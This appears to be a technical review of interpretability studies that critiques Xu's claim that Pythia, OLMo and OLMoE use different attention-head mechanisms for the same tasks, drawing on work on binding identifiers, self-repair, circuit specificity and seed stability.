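
### Where OLMo and OLMoE agree

| Change in accuracy (points) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
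|---|---|---|---|
| City heads removed | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Previous-token heads removed | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Induction heads removed | −13.8 | −17.6 | about −6 |
| One random set, matched to the city heads | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

Previous-token heads are the primary screen in both OLMo and OLMoE, and each model loses about 41% of its correct answers without them. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's overall claim that no two results in the panel match.

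The agreement is less certain for OLMo. Removing its previous-token heads does only 5.4 points more damage than removing its city heads, even though there are nine previous-token heads and only five city heads. Some of the nine are also induction heads, which OLMo needs for this task as well. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads does far more damage than removing any other set.

These previous-token heads could link each name to its city. One could copy "Mary" to the position of "lives", a second in a later layer could copy it on to "in", and a third could copy it to "Paris". The model could then find the city marked with the right name. Xu didn't trace these connections, so this is only one way to explain the drops. Pythia loses little without its previous-token heads, so it may link names to cities another way, but it also gave fewer correct answers to begin with, which left less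 room for a drop.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt approached the same problem by studying what a model's internal vectors contain, without asking which heads put it there. In their main task, a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example, and then asks which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model marks each pair with a binding identifier, a vector that it adds to both members of the pair:

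vector at a name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and f and g represent the words themselves. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

The researchers estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular names and countries. They then used this difference to swap the identifiers without changing any words. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still answered according to the original text, after the correction for position:

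| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries only | 0% | 3% |
| On the names only | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the identifiers for either the names or the cities makes the model give the other person's city, and swapping both restores the match. Random vectors of the same size have almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the identifiers, because the swaps change its answers in the specific way the hypothesis predicts.

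The identifiers also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the identifiers with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy on the original task was 71%, compared with 88% using the task's own identifiers and 31% using random vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the swaps worked better in larger models. They suggest that large models may be converging on the same representations. But in a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model seemed to use a different mechanism, storing each option together with its label without an identifier to link them.

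### Position, name and pointer

Later work found that a marker for "first pair" or "second pair" is not enough for longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three kinds of information that a model could use to retrieve an answer:

- **positional:** the place of the pair in the list
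- **lexical:** the name in the question
- **reflexive:** a pointer to the answer word itself

To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two texts and moved the residual stream at the final position from the second run into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. Here is their design adapted to cities:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Mary, Paris | John, Paris |
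| Pair 2 | John, Rome | Mary, Oslo |
| Pair 3 | Anna, Oslo | Anna, Rome |
| Pair 4 | Tom, Cairo | Tom, Cairo |
| Question about | Tom | Mary |

If the transplanted vector carries "pair 2", the model should answer "Rome", the second city in the first text. If it carries "Mary", the answer should be "Paris". If it points to "Oslo", the answer should be "Oslo". If the transplant has no effect, the answer stays "Cairo".

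In lists of 20 groups, positional information controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour in the middle. There the model tended to choose neighbouring groups, and the other two signals helped it find the right one. The researchers built a formula that combines all three signals and scored how closely its predictions matched the model's probabilities, with 1 being a perfect match. The formula scored 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44 and treating every answer as equally likely scored 0.50.

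Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern across all three families on two tasks, and across ten tasks in two of the models. The panel's prompts have only two pairs, one at each end of the list, so the position of a pair, meaning its order in the list and not the location of its words, could be enough to answer them. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent locations of two names' vectors, the answers hardly changed.

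### What a screen for attention heads would miss

These studies are good evidence that models from several families share a strategy for binding, in which they mark the members of each pair and later search for a match. They don't show that the models use the same heads. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at one position, which shows what information the model uses but not which heads supplied it.

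Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined both levels. Each of their texts describes three objects in three boxes, then a swap of the contents of two boxes, and the model must say what one of them contains. Oh and Demberg found circuits of 38 to 83 heads in two Gemma and two Llama models. Keeping only the circuit's heads gave 71% to 91% accuracy, compared with 34% to 38% for random sets of the same size. All four models seemed to keep the original pairs of object and box and apply the swap only when answering.

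The families differed in how the heads find the match. Oh and Demberg shifted the identifiers in the queries, the keys or both, for a group of heads that direct the search. The table shows how far attention moved towards the other box and object, as a change in the logarithm of the attention ratio:

| Model | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
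| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

If a head compares an identifier in its query with one in its keys, the effects of shifting both should cancel out. They do in the Gemma models but not in the Llama models, where most of the effect comes from the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that the strategy is shared and the implementation varies by family. The evidence for a Gemma pattern comes mostly from the 9-billion-parameter model, since the effects in the larger Gemma model are about a tenth as big. The similarity between the circuits may partly result from the method, because the researchers sorted the heads in every model into the same five roles, taken from earlier work on LLaMA 7B.

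The earlier circuit shows how a screen like Xu's can miss part of the mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the circuit's heads by function. Fourteen heads attend to the label of the right box and five attend to the label in the question. Together they locate the answer, and other heads then retrieve it. A screen for attention to the answer, like the panel's city screen, could find the heads that retrieve the object but would miss those that locate it.

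The shared strategy might not require attention. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a small transformer and a network with no attention heads to recall which attribute went with which name. Swapping the estimated identifiers changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time in both networks. Researchers don't yet know how the network without attention produces and uses its identifiers.

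So Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE could all use identifiers to bind names to cities and still respond differently when Xu removes the same type of head. It isn't known whether all three use identifiers. The clearest evidence for identifiers comes from much larger models, and Feng and Steinhardt found that the effect weakens in smaller ones, so a 1-billion-parameter model may rely on something else. Their swap needs only a model's internal vectors, so researchers could run it on all three models with Xu's prompts.

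## Whether different ablation results show different mechanisms

On all four tasks, there is a gap between how a model responds to an ablation and how it does the task. Xu concludes that the models share their abilities but not the mechanisms behind them, which requires four premises:

1. The three models have the same ability.
2. Each screen selects comparable heads in each model.
3. The heads whose removal does the most damage are the model's main mechanism for the task.
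4. The type of head that does the most damage differs from model to model.

Whether language models share a mechanism depends on how closely one compares them. The same is true of the vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods to which Xu compares the models. Xu says these animals all see but use different families of protein, yet the light-sensitive proteins in all three groups are opsins.

### Equal scores and equal abilities

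The first premise is best supported for the name task, where all three models almost always prefer the right name. But all the prompts follow one template, and a model can score almost perfectly on one template and still have a weakness, like the one Wang and colleagues exposed in GPT-2 small by repeating the recipient's name. Two models that tie on Xu's prompts could differ widely on prompts that repeat the name.

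The successor scores are close too, at 76.3% to 80.5%, but models could get similar scores by succeeding on very different prompts. Of the 118 prompts, 94 are number sequences and the other 24 are days, months and ordinals. A model would score 79.7% if it continued every number sequence and failed on all the other prompts, or if it got all the others right but missed 24 number sequences.

On the city task the premise fails outright, since Pythia is much worse than the other two models at choosing between the cities.

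A stricter check would use several templates and compare which prompts each model gets wrong. If the models fail on different prompts, a difference in their attention heads may reflect a difference in what they can do.

### When one rule selects unlike heads

Xu applies the same rules to every model, but a fixed rule can still return unlike heads. The name-mover screen ranks heads by the ratio of their attention to the recipient's name to their attention to the giver's. The five selected heads have these ratios:

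| Rank | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.93 | 4.25 | 7.66 |
| 2 | 9.09 | 3.75 | 4.88 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 2.78 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 4.66 | 2.25 | 2.17 |

Pythia's fifth head is more selective for the recipient than OLMo's first. In OLMo and OLMoE the ratios level off, so the sixth head may be about as selective as the fifth, and ablating only the top five may leave part of the group working.

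The S-inhibition sets match better across models than the name-mover sets. The selected heads put 20% to 50% of their attention on the giver's name in Pythia, 17% to 47% in OLMo and 26% to 55% in OLMoE. Comparisons between models are therefore safer for the S-inhibition screen.

The previous-token sets contain more heads than the task-specific ones, which affects any comparison of which screen does the most damage. Xu could avoid both problems by removing the top head under each screen, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and comparing the full curves of damage against number of heads removed.

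None of the screens selects feed-forward blocks. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the name task well after they removed any one block except the first, but not after they removed all the blocks beyond the first layer. Removing that many blocks might break almost any task, so the result doesn't show what the blocks contribute. On the greater-than task, though, GPT-2 small compares the years in its feed-forward blocks, and the panel models could do the same even if different heads supply the starting year.

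### Self-repair

Removing attention heads sometimes does little damage, either because the model doesn't need them or because other components make up for the loss, as the backup name-mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this second case self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the logit that the top answer would otherwise have lost. Some later attention layers contributed more to that logit, and late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower it, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues suggested,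 can't explain self-repair in general.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads in several models, including Pythia 1B, on a million tokens of its own training data. They defined it as:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

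Many late heads in Pythia 1B showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly across heads and tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Part of the self-repair comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated, as a rough guide, that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

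They also remark that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. They call this anecdotal, and in Wang's copying test on GPT-2 small, other heads did replace a missing previous-token head. But if the remark holds for the panel models, ranking heads by ablation damage will place previous-token heads above name-movers even when both are equally important in the intact model.

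#### One circuit with different backups

Self-repair can also make two models with the same circuit look different. Imagine that both use one group of heads to mark the repeated name and a second group to copy the other name, but that they have backups for different groups:

| Heads removed | Model A: backup for copying | Model B: backup for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Marking heads | −80 points | −5 points |
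| Copying heads | −5 points | −80 points |

The primary ablation screens give different results even though the intact models work identically. The models do differ in their backup components, which matters to anyone who wants to disable an ability, but this is a smaller claim than saying they use different mechanisms.

A difference in duplicate-token heads could explain why removing the previous-token heads lowers Pythia's score on the name task by 82 points but doesn't lower OLMo's. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads detect a repeated name without relying on previous-token heads. If OLMo has a strong set of duplicate-token heads and Pythia doesn't, OLMo could lose its previous-token heads and still detect the repeat. Removing both sets from OLMo together would test this, but Xu reports a joint ablation of heads from two screens only for Pythia.

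According to Rushing and Nanda, a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones belong in a circuit. This helps a researcher who only needs to decide whether a head belongs. But Xu's argument depends on the order of the screens, which an underestimate can change more easily.

#### Ablations as doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the components behind self-repair already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than reacting to damage, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition.

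They tested this on four models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, which had to say whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false twin with the same wording except for one fact. In every model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values and measured what later components contributed:

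contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the dose, which is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the twin, and 0 halfway between. "Own" is the part of a component's contribution that doesn't depend on the neuron, and γ is negative for a component that opposes the neuron. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

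This matters when comparing models because the same ablation can give different doses. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which moves the neuron well past its value on the false twin. On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the original signal. Mean ablation sets the neuron near the midpoint on average. If Xu did use it, according to the panel paper, the problem is smaller, but it can still be large on prompts where the two values are close together.

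Ahmad and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from one task and from single neurons, so it doesn't settle how whole heads behave. They also found that the final division explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, which conflicts with Rushing and Nanda's account of its role.

### Damage that isn't specific to a task

The largest drop can also mislead in the opposite way, when many tasks need the removed components. Huang's audit had already shown that removing certain heads can hurt a task more than removing any random set, without clear evidence that those heads are specific to the task. Li and Subramani tested this kind of specificity on a larger scale.

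They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and feed-forward block with EAP-IG, a fast approximation to activation patching:

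score = (output on corrupted prompt − output on clean prompt) · average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the component's output would affect the log-probability of the right answer. The researchers averaged it over five points between the two prompts. They took the top 10% of components for each example as that example's circuit, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They repeated the procedure with RelP, which calculates the gradient differently, and with single neurons instead of whole components.

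The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed instead.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

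Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent from one example to the next, but under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. The gap was larger under RelP because of the two Gemma models, where it was 13.1 and 13.7 points, while in the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but shared few neurons from one example to the next. The exception to this specificity was the name task, where removing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

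The two methods also identified different components as important. For the same task and model, their circuits shared on average 23% of their combined components. Under EAP-IG alone, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. So the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Xu used one method throughout, so a change of method can't by itself have produced the differences between the panel models, but another way of selecting heads might have produced a different list of primary screens.

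Feed-forward blocks may account for much of the low specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit for an addition problem contained 23.7 of the model's 26 feed-forward blocks and almost no heads. Removing nearly all of these blocks would probably make the model fail at any task. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about such tests than direct evidence about small sets of heads like Xu's.

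#### Heads that many tasks need

Removing a few heads can impair one ability while leaving others nearly intact. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed random groups of heads from three Llama and three Qwen models and used a regression to estimate how much each head mattered. Removing the five heads ranked most important for mathematics from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0.

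Before reporting such heads, however, the researchers set aside others that kept appearing for different tasks. They call these "universal heads". The table shows the change in points when they removed one such head from each model:

| Model and head (layer.head) | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
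| Llama 3.2 3B, 1.23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 1.31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

A single head can clearly support many unrelated tasks. Without head 1.29, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated one sentence on the word problems and answered every task in one coding test with the same prime-number function. But "universal" overstates the finding, since swearing and rhyming often survived, the general scores of the two Qwen models barely fell, and the paper lists no such head for Qwen 2.5 3B.

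All the universal heads are in the first two layers. In the panel models, previous-token heads concentrate in the first four, so Xu's previous-token sets could include heads of this kind. Bair and colleagues didn't test Pythia or OLMo, but the panel itself provides a partial check, because Xu removed the same previous-token set on every task:

| Change in accuracy (points) | Name task | Greater-than | Successor | City task |
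|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | 0 | −28.0 | −5.8 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −0.2 | – | −32.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | +26 | −6.0 | −57.6 | −37.6 |

Xu gives the missing value only in a chart. If the whole network depended on these heads, removing them should harm every task. Instead, Pythia loses most of its accuracy on the names task and none on the greater-than task, which uses years, and OLMoE improves on names. This suggests that general damage didn't cause Pythia's 82-point drop. The check is incomplete because accuracy on the greater-than task can miss a partial loss, and because removing even Bair and colleagues' universal heads left some tasks unharmed.

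### Whether the primary screens really differ

Xu states that no two of the panel's twelve results share a primary screen at a comparable effect size. These are the screens that Xu names, with the change in accuracy unless marked otherwise:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | name-mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | greater-than (−69) | greater-than (logit difference −2.0) | previous-token (−6) |
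| Successor | successor (−38) and previous-token (−28) | successor (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
| City task | none (removing the city heads helps, +37) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

Twelve results make 66 pairs, but only 12 compare two models on the same task. The other 54 pair results from different tasks, and a screen built for one task can't be the primary screen on another. The two models share a primary screen in 4 of the 12 same-task pairs: Pythia and OLMo on both greater-than and successor, Pythia and OLMoE on successor, and OLMo and OLMoE on the city task.

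Effect sizes differ greatly within each of the first three pairs, so Xu's wording excludes them. It doesn't exclude the last pair, because OLMo and OLMoE lose almost the same share of their correct answers on the city task. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two such drops is about 3 points, so the 5.6-point difference here could be chance. Xu doesn't define "comparable", but the claim holds only if it means a difference smaller than 5.6 points.

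The choice of score also changes the list. Measured by logit difference, ablating OLMoE's greater-than heads does slightly more damage than ablating its previous-token heads, so all three models would have the same primary screen on the greater-than task. The table also doesn't show that the S-inhibition losses in Pythia and OLMo are nearly equal on the name task.

The three models' different labels are also weak evidence on their own, because if each model's primary screen on the name task were drawn at random from the four candidates, all three would differ 37.5% of the time. The sizes of the effects are much more informative. The largest contrast is in the previous-token heads, where Pythia and OLMo differ by 88 points on the name task, far more than uncertainty about prompts could explain.

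#### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Xu's reuse of the same prompts favours whichever screen happened to do well on them. This bias can't matter much for Pythia's name result, because the first and second screens are 49 points apart. OLMoE's greater-than result is much closer, with 30 prompts lost for one set and 23 for the other. The totals don't show how many prompts were lost for both sets. If none were, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. If all 23 were, it would arise about 2% of the time.

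Xu anticipates the complaint that trying several screens until one works is "a fishing expedition", and replies that ablating the selected heads does more damage than ablating random ones. This shows that the selected heads matter more than random ones, at least where the control is adequate, but not that the same screen would work best on new prompts. Splitting the prompts, as Huang did, would test that. Li and Subramani did something similar, using 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 separate ones to test it.

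### The missing test between models

Even if every premise held, the panel would have no statistical test of its main conclusion. The matched-random null compares heads within one model, so passing it in one model but not in another doesn't establish that the two models differ.

The name-mover results show why. Subtracting the average damage from random heads gives the extra damage from the selected ones:

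| Name-mover heads | Drop | Average random drop | Extra damage | SD of random drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 17 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 18 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 5.1 |

Ablating OLMoE's heads does clearly more damage than ablating random ones, and ablating OLMo's doesn't, so Xu calls OLMoE's heads a primary cause and OLMo's a partial secondary one. But the extra damage differs between the two models by only 10.1 points, which is no larger than the noise from choosing random heads (combined SD √(8.8² + 5.1²) = 10.2).

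That noise isn't the right baseline either. To claim that families differ, a researcher needs to know how much two models from the same family differ when only the random seed changes, and how much one model's results change with a new set of prompts. A suitable experiment could work like this:

1. Train or obtain several models per family, identical except for their seeds.
2. Write several templates for each task, and use one of them only to choose screens and cut-offs.
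3. On the other templates, remove equal numbers of heads under every screen, and record the extra damage in both accuracy and logit difference. These numbers form the model's profile.
4. Compare the profiles:

T = average distance between models from different families − average distance between models from the same family

5. Shuffle the family labels and recalculate T for every possible grouping, to see how often chance gives a value as large as the real one.

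A permutation test comparing two families with three models each can't give a p-value below 0.1, because there are only 10 ways to split six models into two equal groups. With four models per family, there are 35 ways, and the p-value can be as low as 0.03. More prompts can't make up for too few models, because all the prompts given to one model share its seed.

The result would affect how we interpret Pythia's 88-point contrast with OLMo. If retrained copies of Pythia all lost between 75 and 90 points without their previous-token heads, and copies of OLMo all lost almost nothing, the contrast would be strong evidence of a family difference. If some copies of Pythia lost 80 points and others lost none, the contrast might be due to which copy Xu happened to test. A large T would still show only that the families depend on different types of head, because components can differ while the computation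 stays the same, as Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on phantom specialization illustrates.

The panel has one trained copy of each model, so nobody can run this test on its data. Xu did train six copies of the 51-million-parameter code-word model from different seeds, and each developed its own set of heads for the task. Xu acknowledges that it is unknown whether the type of head is any more stable across seeds than the particular heads in models with a billion parameters.

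## Whether seed, data or architecture explains the differences

Even if the differences between the panel models are real, the panel can't show what causes them. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu says that the three models "factorize cleanly", with Pythia and OLMo differing only in training data and OLMo and OLMoE only in the mixture of experts. The published details of the models don't support this:

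| Factor | Pythia and OLMo | OLMo and OLMoE | Pythia and OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | differs | differs | differs |
| Training text | differs | differs (the same, according to Xu) | differs |
| Length of training | differs | differs | differs |
| Heads per layer | differs | same | differs |
| Attention and feed-forward in parallel or in turn | differs | same | differs |
| Normalised queries and keys | same | differs | differs |
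| Mixture of experts | same | differs | differs |

Every pair differs in at least five of these seven ways, or four if Xu is right about OLMo's training text. Evidence about any single cause has to come from experiments that change fewer things at once.

### Six copies of one small model

The simplest experiment changes only the seed. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the 51-million-parameter code-word model six times, and all six copies learned to recall the code word. In each copy, Xu selected the heads whose participation ratio changed most during training:

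| Seed | Selected heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

Five copies have the heads in the last three of their eight layers, and one has them in the first, layer 0. That copy could be using a different method. A head in layer 0 receives only the token embeddings, so it would have to recognise the code word from its embedding alone, which is possible because all the code words come from a fixed list of 512. A later head could also use the surrounding sentence.

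Xu then removed each of two copies' selected heads from both copies. The table shows how often the model still recalled the code word:

| Heads removed | Seed 42 | Seed 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Seed 42's heads (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Seed 271's heads (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |

The seed 42 model can do the task without the heads that the seed 271 model uses, and even removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 lowers its accuracy by less than 2 points. But the seed 271 model loses about half its accuracy without the heads that the seed 42 model uses. A figure caption in the paper describes such swaps as having no effect, which is true only for the seed 42 model.

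Xu concludes that both circuits share the four layer-0 heads and that seed 271 also uses later heads. The shared heads are unlikely, because head numbers are arbitrary labels. A layer of 16 heads contains 1,820 possible sets of four, so two separately trained copies would rarely depend on the same set. More likely, seed 271 depends on layer 0 in general, and removing almost any four heads there would do similar damage. Xu doesn't report removing random layer-0 heads from seed 271, a control that could settle this. The two copies were also at different training steps, 2,000 for seed 271 and 4,000 for seed 42.

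The six copies show that the seed alone can change which heads a model uses and how deep they are, but not that it can change the type of head, which is what the panel compares. In the seed 42 copy, the selected heads give the code word 42 to 95 times as much attention as a typical other position. Xu doesn't report this measurement for the other five copies, so all six might use the same type of head in different places, as Trott found for previous-token heads across Pythia seeds.

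### Matching heads across seeds

Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns across seeds on a much larger scale. They trained 26 designs of GPT-style model with 2 to 12 layers. Each design with up to 8 layers had 50 copies, and each 12-layer design had 5. They gave every copy the same 100 prompts and recorded each head's matrix of attention weights, A. For a head h in one copy and a head g in another:

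similarity(h, g) = the average over prompts of the cosine similarity between A(h) and A(g)

stability of h = the average over the other copies of h's highest similarity to any head in the same layer

Taking the best match avoids the problem that head numbers are arbitrary. A stability of 1 means that every other copy has a head in that layer with an identical attention pattern.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was roughly 40% to 80% of the way through the model. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly. The middle heads were also the least like other heads in their own layer, so when one had no direct match, there were fewer similar heads to match it with instead.

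In a 16-layer model, the same range would cover roughly layers 6 to 11, counting from 0. Those layers contain 14 of the 30 name-mover and S-inhibition heads that Xu selected in the panel. Most previous-token heads are in the first four layers, where attention patterns may be more repeatable. A new seed might therefore change the panel's results more for name-movers than for previous-token heads.

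The training recipe also affected stability. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with two optimisers, Adam and AdamW. AdamW includes a form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Using AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward blocks and in all the models without them, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. Families with different recipes could therefore vary by different amounts from seed to seed, so a researcher would have to measure that variation separately in each.

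The similarity measure has two weaknesses. First, attention sinks can hide differences. If two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token and the other 10% on different words, their similarity at that position is about 0.99, even though the 10% may be what matters for a task. Second, short prompts inflate the scores. A perfect previous-token head and a head that always attends to the first token must agree at the first two positions, so their similarity on a prompt of T tokens is 2/T, or 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and part of that fall may come from the measure.

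They also found that the residual stream was more similar across seeds than the attention heads were. This would be consistent with models reaching similar internal states through different heads. However, they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the two scores aren't on the same scale.

### Switching the training text

The most direct evidence on data comes from the 124-million-parameter model in Xu's copying tests. Xu trained it on FineWeb for 17,600 steps, then on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages, for 8,000 more. The same five heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50 before and after the switch. The share of heads that mainly attend to the first token was 20.1% both times.

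This is a mild test, as Xu acknowledges. Both datasets are English web text, the second phase covered only about 0.5 billion tokens, and the model was already well trained. The test also shows only whether an existing circuit survives new data. Pythia and OLMo never shared a training phase, so the relevant question for them is which circuit would have formed if the model had seen different text from the start. To answer it, a researcher would have to train the same architecture from scratch on both datasets, with several seeds for each.

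### When circuits and attention sinks form

Heads can also change roles while the data stays the same. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu followed the three panel models through their public checkpoints. The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had seen at the first checkpoint that met each condition:

| Condition | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
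| At least 10% of heads are first-token heads | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are first-token heads | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| End of training | 300 | 3,048 | 5,117 |

All three models had induction heads within about the first 2% of training, and most of their attention sinks formed much later. The exact times are uncertain because the checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads could have formed at any point before that.

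The sinks grew more gradually in OLMoE than in OLMo, where the share of first-token heads jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture of experts because the two models share their data. But OLMoE's normalised queries and keys are at least as plausible a cause.

The set of induction heads kept changing during training. Xu compared the heads that first passed the screen in each model with those at the end of training. Of all the heads in either set, only 29% to 33% were in both. OLMo only gained heads, but the other two models also lost some. The selectivities of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 when they formed to 3 and 1 at the end of training.

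Three early induction heads in Pythia later became attention sinks and stopped helping the model copy. Removing them lowered copying accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit had just formed, but raised it by 0.3 points at the end of training. In OLMoE, an early induction head became a duplicate-token head, and removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

OLMoE trained on about 17 times as many tokens as Pythia, so the length of training could explain the panel's results. At the end of training, 75.8% of OLMoE's heads were first-token heads, compared with 57.8% of Pythia's after 300 billion tokens. But the order was reversed earlier in OLMoE's training, when its share after 419 billion tokens was only 50.8%. Xu could check whether training length also reverses comparisons on the four tasks by running them on the OLMo and OLMoE checkpoints closest to 300 billion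 tokens.

### Xu's mixture-of-experts hypothesis

Xu proposes an architectural explanation for OLMoE's results in the four-task panel. Under this hypothesis, mixture-of-experts models with about 1 billion active parameters build their circuits for such tasks on previous-token heads, unless the task requires a different attention pattern.

Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing the task-specific heads on three of the four tasks. The gap was large on the successor and city tasks. On the greater-than task, the difference in accuracy was small, and removing the task-specific heads did more damage as measured by logit difference. On the name task, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy.

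The contrast with the dense models is also weaker than Xu suggests. Previous-token heads are the primary screen for OLMo on the city task and for Pythia on the name task, and they share that role for Pythia on the successor task. If the near tie is excluded, OLMoE has two such tasks, as many as Pythia.

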